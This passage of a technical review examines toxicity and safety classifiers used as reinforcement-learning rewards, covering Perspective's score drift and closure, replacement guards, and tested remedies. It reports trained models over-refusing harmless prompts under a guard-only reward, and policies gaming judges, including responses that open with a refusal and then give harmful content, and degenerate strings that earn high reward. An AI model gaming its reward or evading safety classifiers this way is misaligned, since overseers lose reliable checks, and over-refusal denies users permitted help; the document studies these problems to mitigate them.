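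After rescoring, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods despite its lower score, while DAPT looked better. This is probably because UDDIA's developers had copied the older methods' scores from a 2021 paper instead of rescoring the text. If Perspective was giving the same text lower toxicity scores by the time they scored UDDIA, part of UDDIA's apparent advantage came from the later scoring date.

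Old prompt scores cause a similar problem. Researchers often score new continuations but keep the 2020 scores that divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the five older language models they tested looked more toxic than they had with the old prompt scores, especially on toxic prompts. Some prompts labeled toxic in 2020 were about arthropods and football clubs and were unlikely to lead to toxic text.

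The same caution applies to the reinforcement-learning results for Quark. Lu and colleagues queried Perspective from January to May 2022 but took the scores of every baseline except PPO from the same 2021 paper. Quark's lead over GPT-2 Large and DAPT is therefore based on scores from different periods. Drift could account for part of that lead but not all of it, because human raters also found Quark less toxic than GPT-2 Large.

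Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing generated text with its scores and the scoring date, and rescoring older text before comparing methods. For benchmarks like HELM, they recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model is added. If those scores change, the maintainers should rescore every model.

### How drift would affect training

Rescoring shows how the reward for a given text has changed. The effect on a policy depends on the kind of change and follows from the theory of KL-penalised training and GRPO. Zhang and Yang distinguish between changes that shift all scores, changes that reorder texts, and changes that make a scorer give nearly everything the same score. The table applies this distinction to training and adds a fourth kind, a change of scale.

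| Change in the classifier | Best policy under a KL penalty | GRPO's reward signals |
|---|---|---|
| All toxicity scores fall by 0.1 | No change | No change |
| All gaps between scores halve | Same as doubling β | No change |
| Two texts swap places | Favours the other text | Favour the other text |
| All texts get the same score | Returns to the starting model | Disappear |

Perspective's average scores fell by about 0.1 between 2020 and 2023, but some individual scores fell by more than 0.8 and others rose, so a reward based on them would have ranked many texts differently.

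An updated judge can also stop distinguishing between most of the items it scores. The newer version of Mistral-Small, one of Zhang and Yang's judges, gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a developer reading only the comments could have missed the problem. If a reward gave 93% of a policy's outputs the same score, and the scores were independent, all eight outputs in a GRPO group would tie 56% of the time, and those groups would provide no training signal.

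Drift could affect a training project at four stages.

The Hugging Face tutorial selects prompts by their published scores in RealToxicityPrompts. If a developer chose 256 prompts labelled toxic in 2020, Perspective's 2023 version would score about 120 of them as non-toxic. Much of the training would then go to prompts that rarely lead to toxic text, where the rewards differ little, and GRPO would magnify those small differences. Prompts labelled non-toxic are much less of a problem, because only about 0.3% of them were later scored as toxic. That would be about 30 of the 10,000 non-toxic prompts used to test Quark.

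If the classifier changes between GRPO updates, a uniform shift in its scores cancels out, because GRPO compares outputs scored by the same version. PPO's second network, however, would at first predict rewards on the old scale. If all toxicity scores fell by 0.1, every output would seem 0.1 better than expected until the network adjusted, unless the software subtracted the batch average.

Quark is more exposed because its five groups mix new continuations with old ones that keep their original scores. Suppose the scores in the collection are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, and a classifier update then lowers every new score by 0.1. Once the updated classifier has scored half of the collection, that half will make up about two-thirds of the best group, even if it is no less toxic than the rest. The model would learn to associate the best group's token with somewhat more toxic text than before.

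Lees and colleagues published their description of the new Perspective model in February 2022, while Lu and colleagues were using the service. Perspective could therefore have been updated during Quark's training, but there is no evidence that it was.

Suppose a developer pauses training when the policy's outputs have an average toxicity of 0.38, and Jigsaw updates Perspective during the break. If the new version lowers the average to 0.28, as it did for the web continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, the logged reward will rise from 0.62 to 0.72 even though the policy has not changed. A rule to stop training when average toxicity falls below 0.3 would end the run immediately.

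This jump is large compared with real training gains. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, PPO with the whole-output reward lowered maximum toxicity by 0.062. The developer could detect the problem by saving some outputs before the break and rescoring them afterwards.

A trained policy keeps what it learned from the old classifier, including mistakes that Jigsaw later corrected. The 2020 version gave the sentence about arthropods a toxicity score 0.73 higher than the 2023 version did. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the 2020 version would write that sentence, relative to a text whose score hadn't changed, about 1,500 times less often than the best policy under the 2023 version. To undo this, the developer would have to retrain the policy with the corrected classifier.

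The developer cannot reproduce the original reward once the old version of the classifier is gone. If the policy scores worse under the new version, it may have exploited the old one, or the new version may simply be stricter. Also rescoring the starting model's outputs helps distinguish these explanations. If only the trained policy's scores get worse, exploitation becomes more likely.

### The lack of direct evidence on trained models

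These effects on training are predictions. Pozzobon and colleagues measured changes in published scores, benchmark rankings and comparisons between methods, but they did not train a policy before and after an update. No published study seems to have measured how an update to a toxicity classifier affected a policy trained to optimize its scores.

The most closely related training study is *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), which fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on preferences that change over time, giving recent comparisons more weight than old ones. It trains the model directly on preference data, without an outside classifier as the reward, so it addresses changes in human preferences rather than changes in a classifier.

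Zhang and Yang tested a related question with text proposals, which they had revised over six rounds using a judge's scores. They then checked whether the improvements were specific to that judge. They found no moderate or large effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. Six revisions also put much less pressure on a scorer than thousands of training updates, and the revisions didn't change any model's parameters.

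A direct test would require two versions of the same classifier. Researchers could train one policy against each version, or switch versions halfway through a run, and then have people rate the results. They cannot do this with Perspective because Jigsaw has not released the old versions.

### Why a classifier cannot simply stay frozen

A frozen classifier would make rewards reproducible, but it would become outdated as language changed. "Gammon", for example, once meant only ham but is now also a British political insult. Fixed word lists have the same problem. According to *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025), outdated lists miss new slurs and can flag harmless language. *HALTT* (2026) cites earlier research in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on text from periods far from their training data.

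New insults can cause false negatives when developers use a frozen classifier as a training reward. Newer language models learn recent slang from recent web text, and they could use an insult missing from the classifier's training data without losing any reward.

Measuring how fast classifiers become outdated is difficult. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models were worse at detecting hateful posts from later years and better at recognising harmless ones. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Scores fell clearly for two of the four fixed RoBERTa classifiers and hardly changed for the other two.

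Much of the reported decline could come from a change in the mix of posts rather than from ageing. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 score of zero for hateful posts in every year, while its score for harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. If it labelled every post harmless, these figures imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. That change alone would lower the F1 score for hateful posts from 0.70 to 0.58 for a classifier that always caught 70% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 30% of harmless ones. Perspective's score fell only from 0.49 to 0.44, but Jigsaw had been retraining it, so the result is weak evidence about frozen classifiers.

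In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined term of the same meaning. The replacement changed Perspective's label for 2.9% of the sentences and the four RoBERTa classifiers' labels for 3.5% to 6.5%. Perspective also had the highest overall F1 score. This comparison is cleaner because only one word differs within each pair, and it modestly supports the idea that retraining helped, although Perspective and the RoBERTa classifiers also differed in other ways.

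Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the secrecy but agree that changes in slurs and coded language justified updates. If Jigsaw had kept old versions available, a developer could have finished a training run with one version and then checked the policy with a newer one.

### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw's closure notice sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, "less demand for a standalone tool" of this kind, and its own move to new challenges. It accepted requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026 and is not helping users move to another service.

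The February deadline already made new training projects difficult, because they depended on larger quotas. After December, nobody will be able to resume a run that uses Perspective as the reward, repeat one exactly, or score a new model for comparison with old results. Policies already trained will still work, but steering methods that call Perspective on each output will stop working.

The closure could go unnoticed if a program treated each failed request as a toxicity score of 0. Every output would then receive the maximum reward of 1, so the log would show perfect results while GRPO received no signal.

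Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining data on score distributions. Researchers could use the models to reproduce old rewards and test how drift affects training.

### The archive of scores

Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective scores for 77 public datasets between May 22 and August 28, 2026, to preserve some of what will be lost when Perspective closes. They submitted 6,162,826 records and obtained scores for 5,897,618 (95.7%). Most failures involved languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish.

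The archive contains scores for six attributes, including toxicity, insult and threat. It covers nearly two million Civil Comments records, about 198,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and the test sentences from HateCheck and *Lost in Moderation*. It records the query time for each score because Perspective provides no version number. It stores record identifiers instead of the texts, so users must get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available.

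Researchers who build a new classifier can run it on the same texts to see where it differs from Perspective. They can also compare the 2026 scores for RealToxicityPrompts with those from 2020 and 2023 to see whether scores kept falling. Hartmann and colleagues leave measuring this drift to future work.

The archive could contain scores from more than one version of Perspective, since the collection took over three months. Two German-language datasets, with 12,977 records between them, allow a small check. They appear twice because separate copies were public, and Hartmann and colleagues scored each copy independently. If the copies were scored on different days, any disagreement between their scores would suggest that Perspective changed in the meantime.

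The archive cannot replace Perspective as a reward, because it has scores only for existing text and a policy in training writes new text. A developer could use archived scores to filter one of the 77 datasets. An algorithm like Quark could also start from archived examples, since Lu and colleagues allow its first collection of text to come from an existing dataset. But in the next round the model would write its own continuations, which would have no archived scores.

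## Tests of remedies

Once Perspective closes, developers who want a toxicity reward will need another classifier. The archived scores can show where a replacement disagrees with Perspective, but not which of the two is right. A new classifier can also have its own biases and loopholes. Researchers have tested remedies for some of these problems, mostly by training small models with reinforcement learning. None of the tests below measured whether the trained model kept a dialect.

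### Replacements for Perspective

The table compares four alternatives.

| Classifier | Can a developer fix the version? | What counts as harmful | What it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes, by keeping a copy | Jigsaw's idea of toxicity | Comments and labels from three Jigsaw competitions |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Yes, until OpenAI retires that version | 13 categories that OpenAI defines | Public, partner and user data, expert labels, synthetic examples |
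| Llama Guard | Yes, by keeping a copy | A policy written into the prompt | Meta's Llama model and Meta's safety data |
| ShieldGemma | Yes, by keeping a copy | A policy written into the prompt | Google's Gemma model and Google's safety data |

Detoxify is the closest substitute for Perspective, so it probably shares many of Perspective's errors. Unitary's *Detoxify endpoints* says Detoxify was trained on data from the three Jigsaw competitions. The model card for one version, *unbiased toxic roberta*, warns that comments containing swearwords will probably count as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A policy trained against Detoxify could therefore lose the same friendly uses of profanity. Hartmann and colleagues report that Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

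The categories in OpenAI's moderation endpoint include harassment, hate and violence, but not rudeness in general. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If training penalizes flags, a policy could learn to refuse without explaining why.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that the endpoint's model, too, may treat demographic groups differently. To reduce this bias, OpenAI added synthetic sentences to the training data, such as "[subject] is selfish", labeled hateful when the subject was a group and safe when it was an object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 such examples raised an earlier version's average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. That gain in accuracy doesn't measure how much bias remained. The published example could even strengthen the link between group names and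 hate, because its safe sentences aren't about people.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let developers write their own definition of harm, which could solve the mismatch between Jigsaw's definition and the purpose of a training run. The choice of definition can greatly change a guard's measured accuracy. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for a guard that can label text "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. On one set of user prompts, the largest version's F1 score was 91.4% when "controversial" counted as unsafe and 76.0% when it counted as safe. On another set, the same guard scored 68.9% and 82.8%, respectively.

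A flexible definition doesn't guarantee accuracy. Across seven English sets of model responses, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives average scores of 70.7% for Llama Guard 3, 62.2% for the smaller ShieldGemma and 83.9% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Qwen's developers chose the tests, so the ranking may favour their own model.

### What a fixed version can and cannot do

Pinning means using one fixed version of a classifier throughout a project. It stops drift, because the same parameters and settings give the same text the same score. Developers can pin Detoxify, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma by saving the model files. For Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, they also have to save the written policy used in the prompt, since changing it can change the scores.

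OpenAI's API reference, *Moderations*, lists both "omni-moderation-latest", whose underlying model can change, and a dated version from September 2024, contrary to Hartmann and colleagues' objection that the endpoint has only the first name. OpenAI warns that upgrades to the model behind "latest" may require developers to recalibrate any policy based on its scores. Developers can avoid this by requesting the dated version, but only for as long as OpenAI keeps it running. OpenAI regularly retires older models and has already deprecated text-moderation-007, an earlier fixed version of its moderation model.

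Pinning keeps the classifier unchanged, which stops drift but also preserves bias. If a pinned classifier gives harmless AAE a higher toxicity score, it will do so in every training run, and repeating the run won't average the error out. The developer also misses any later correction, although newer versions are not always better. In the Qwen comparison, average F1 on responses in several languages was 65.8% for Llama Guard 3 and 53.4% for Llama Guard 4.

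### A reward trained to recognise identities

Faal, Schmitt and Yu tried to remove identity bias from the reward itself with a method called Reinforce-Detoxify, which they describe in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*. They trained one classifier on six tasks, using Jigsaw's set of 1.8 million comments. Two tasks were to detect toxicity and name its type, and the other four were to recognise mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. The tasks shared most of the classifier's parameters, presumably so that it would learn to treat "Muslim" as the name of a religious group and not as a sign of abuse. Only the toxicity output served as the reward.

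They then trained the smallest GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty. To test it, they gave it sentence openings from Wikipedia about different groups of people. The model wrote 20 continuations of each, and Perspective scored them.

| Subject of the prompt | Toxicity probability, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 0.374, 0.018 | 83.6, 83.3 |
| African Americans | 0.447, 0.018 | 83.4, 78.2 |
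| Asian Americans | 0.375, 0.034 | 81.4, 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 0.430, 0.020 | 81.1, 74.2 |
| Women | 0.525, 0.022 | 71.2, 77.7 |
| Men | 0.434, 0.020 | 73.5, 76.2 |
| Religious beliefs | 0.453, 0.020 | 71.2, 95.1 |

Toxicity fell sharply for every group, and the gap between prompts about African Americans and European Americans disappeared. Fluency held up except on religion, where perplexity rose by a third.

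These results don't show that the identity tasks were responsible. Faal and colleagues never trained a policy against an ordinary toxicity classifier for comparison, and any strong toxicity reward might have closed the gaps by pushing all the scores close to zero. In their comparison of the classifiers, adding the extra tasks raised the F1 score for detecting toxic comments from 0.77 to 0.89 and improved both precision and recall, but they didn't report errors separately for comments that mention a group.

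The grading is also circular, since the reward model learned from Jigsaw's labels and Perspective graded the results. A low toxicity score after a prompt about Muslims could mean that the model wrote politely about them or changed the subject. Even after training, prompts about groups were four to seven times as likely as ordinary non-toxic prompts to produce a flagged continuation. Faal and colleagues attribute such differences to bias in the language model, but some could come from Perspective overrating the toxicity of identity terms.

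The study had no AAE prompts. Detecting that a comment mentions race doesn't enable a classifier to identify the meaning of a comment in dialect, and the labels would still contain the annotators' misreadings. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, telling annotators about dialect changed their judgments, but apparently nobody has trained a policy on a reward built from such labels.

Without the KL penalty, the policy in the study wrote meaningless strings, such as "cour cour cour", that earned a good toxicity reward.

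### A second reward and separate graders

A toxicity or safety reward can also fail by encouraging refusals. Qwen's developers tested a remedy for this with Qwen3-4B, the small model that learned to refuse almost everything when a guard's verdict was its only reward. Their combined reward starts from a separate reward model's helpfulness score. An unsafe response gets the lower of that score and −10, and a refusal gets the lower of that score and −5. A safe and useful reply therefore earns the most reward. All the training prompts were harmful requests.

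The results without visible reasoning were as follows:

| Measure | Before | Guard only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Win rate in general conversation | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| Competition mathematics | 19.1% | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| Programming | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.7% |
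| Knowledge questions | 41.7% | 42.0% | 40.8% |

The combined reward solved the refusal problem in this test and left general ability about the same. Accuracy fell more with visible reasoning, from 55.9% to 51.2% on the knowledge questions. The guard-only reward also lowered accuracy, to 53.1%, so adding helpfulness can explain only part of the drop.

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the guard-only model refused about 2,135 prompts, at least 135 of them harmless. That count is a more direct sign of over-refusal than the overall rate.

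Qwen's developers used two other models as graders because the policy might have learned to fool Qwen3Guard, which supplied the reward. WildGuard found 1.9% of the combined-reward model's answers unsafe, while Qwen3-235B found 13.5%. If WildGuard had been the only grader, the combined reward would have looked almost as safe as the guard-only reward.

Neither grader was fully independent. Another version of Qwen3-235B had helped label the guard's training data, so the two could share errors. The helpfulness model could also add its own bias. All 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested preferred mainstream English to African American English generated by rule-based conversion, and Qwen's tests didn't cover dialect.

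### Ensembles and uncertainty

Averaging several classifiers should make it harder for a policy to exploit the errors of any one of them. The benefit depends on how similar the errors are. If J judges have errors of equal size and average correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, report that four judges in one audit were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, that means a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

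Disagreement between judges can't reveal the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that if every judge overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if the response were that much better. Similarly, if five toxicity classifiers all penalised AAE by 0.05, the penalty would cause no disagreement between them, and averaging their scores would not remove it.

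They also tested ensembles by selection, a form of steering. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and judges chose one. Perfect choices would have been correct for 36.7% of the problems. The average of five judges chose a correct answer for 10.0%, and the best single judge for 7.5%. That difference could be due to chance, but the ensemble did beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points. More complicated ways of combining the judges did no better than the plain average.

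Reinforcement learning is a harder test of an ensemble. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators improved at grade-school mathematics for a while, but then its accuracy fell as the ensemble's reward kept rising. The same collapse had occurred with a single evaluator, and the ensemble only made the reward smoother.

This is compatible with the proof in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that averaging reward models can reduce reward hacking. The proof relies on the average being close to the true reward. Averaging models from different training runs removes errors that vary between runs, but if every run used the same biased labels, the average will still have that bias.

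Another approach is to lower the reward when the reward model is uncertain, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes as a natural defence against reward hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a range of likely rewards for each response and uses the width of that range to stabilise GRPO. Lowering the reward in this way could discourage strange text of a kind absent from the reward model's training data.

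The same caution could do harm when applied to a dialect. Suppose a classifier gives harmless AAE and mainstream sentences the same average score, but its uncertainty is 0.15 for AAE and 0.05 for mainstream English because its training data contained less AAE. If the developer subtracts the uncertainty from the reward, AAE sentences lose 0.10 more than mainstream ones. With β at 0.1, the KL formula then makes the mainstream sentence 2.7 times as likely as the AAE one, although the classifier had no bias on average. The method also doesn't help when a classifier is wrong but its uncertainty is low.

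### Checking a judge before and during training

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) looked for confident errors directly. Jev is a commercial judge that answers a fixed written question, such as whether a response provides harmful content, with a single probability. Lee, Moon and colleagues treated a verdict as confident if Jev gave either answer a probability of at least 0.93, and they checked Jev in four stages.

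| Stage | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Fixed the question and the cut-off, using 100 labelled responses | Confident verdicts were 95.9% accurate |
| Offline test | Looked for confident errors on human-labelled responses | Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never wrongly flagged a harmless one |
| Trial training | Tracked how much harmful text Jev confidently passed | The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward |
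| Human audit | Had two people label 200 outputs from late in training | 13.3% of the suspected misses were harmful |

The offline test predicted where harmful text would remain. In one run with Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently missed rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, because training removed harmful responses more quickly when Jev could detect them. But as a share of all responses to harmful prompts, the confident misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. Someone who looked only at the increase could have concluded that the policy was exploiting the judge.

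The offline test couldn't predict the effect of the reward's form, because the same judge gives the same offline results whichever form is used. When Lee and colleagues converted Jev's probability to a reward of 1 or 0, confidently missed harm rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. The 1-or-0 reward may have done worse because it gave training less information. All eight rewards were identical in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% when the probability was the reward.

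Standard benchmarks would not have revealed this, because the share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, still fell from 28.7% to about 16% with the yes-or-no reward. The trial runs were also necessary because the loophole a policy exploits first depends partly on what it already tends to write, as Lyu and colleagues found for mathematical judges.

WildGuard did worse in one respect. When it supplied the reward, the harm it confidently missed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs, according to a second judge, gpt-oss-120b. Most of these responses opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. Feng and colleagues had fooled WildGuard by adding refusals themselves, but here a policy produced the combination during reinforcement learning. The evidence is limited because the rise was significant in only one run and nobody checked the responses by hand.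 Qwen3Guard, the main grader, labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a study with one grader could have missed the problem.

The human audit found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, and stronger judges with a written definition of harm missed nearly all of them too. GPT-4o mini caught none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one each. But the two annotators often disagreed and never both labeled any of the ten harmful, so some may be borderline cases rather than obvious failures.

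GPT-4o mini also served as the reward in four runs. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to between 6% and 8% on Llama and between 17% and 20% on Qwen2.5 7B. With Jev's probability as the reward, the share was 4% and 15% in the Llama runs and about 5% in both Qwen runs. In one of the GPT-4o mini runs on Llama, 73% of attacks succeeded at step 100 and 8% at step 300, so a single test at the end would have missed a serious failure during training.

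Adding a helpfulness score to Jev's safety reward reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama to 1.7% and 3.3%. Another model rated the trained Llama's answers better than the original's 59% and 53% of the time, compared with 23% and 34% without the helpfulness score. The trained models still refused too many harmless prompts. On a set of difficult harmless prompts, one Llama run refused 43%, up from 29% before training, and one Qwen run refused 70%, up from 18%.

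Lee and colleagues also repeated the offline test when Jev's developer released a new version. Rescoring 4,324 responses cost $0.14, and the two versions agreed on at least 98% of each dataset. The new version made 29 confident misses, and the old one made 30. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the trial training too, because agreement on old responses doesn't show what a policy will learn to write.

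### A dialect check before training

A small dialect bias could pass all of these checks. If a judge gives a harmless response in mainstream English a harm probability of 0.01 and the same response in AAE 0.06, both verdicts are confident and correct. But when the harm probability is subtracted from the reward, the AAE response receives 0.05 less than the mainstream English one.

A developer can look for such a gap by scoring matched pairs of harmless texts in the two dialects. Suppose the average reward is 0.05 lower for AAE, and β is also 0.05. By the KL formula, the odds of mainstream English over AAE rise by a factor of

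exp(0.05 ÷ 0.05) = e, or about 2.7.

If the starting model answered a group of users in AAE 20% of the time, the best policy would do so about 8% of the time.

The first weakness of this estimate is its imprecision when there are few pairs. If the gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for the average gap with 100 pairs runs from about 0.01 to 0.09, so the factor could be anything from 1.2 to 6. With 2,500 pairs, the factor's range narrows to between 2.3 and 3.2.

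The average penalty also doesn't show which texts are penalised most. If half of the AAE texts receive no penalty and the other half receive 0.10, the average is still 0.05. AAE as a whole then becomes only 1.8 times rarer relative to mainstream English, but the penalised half becomes 7.4 times rarer. The model might keep a few mild features of the dialect and lose the rest.

Real training may not come near the best policy. Lee and colleagues mostly used a β of 0.001, for which the formula gives a factor of exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. A run of 300 steps can't produce a change that large. Early in their GRPO runs on Llama with the probability reward, the standard deviation averaged about 0.06 in groups whose rewards differed. A gap of 0.05 would be about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a strong signal if a group contains responses in both dialects. If the policy never writes AAE during training,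 the gap has no direct effect.

The estimate also leaves out the other parts of the reward, such as a helpfulness model, which could add to the penalty or cancel it. The classifier may score matched texts written by people differently from the model's own sentences. The check also measures only what the policy would write, not how well it would understand AAE.

The check is probably more useful for comparing classifiers than for forecasting. A developer could score the same pairs with Detoxify, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and divide each gap by the typical spread of that classifier's scores on the starting model's outputs. A classifier with a smaller gap would be a better candidate for trial training, provided it also catches enough harmful text, because a classifier that gave everything the same score would have no dialect gap.
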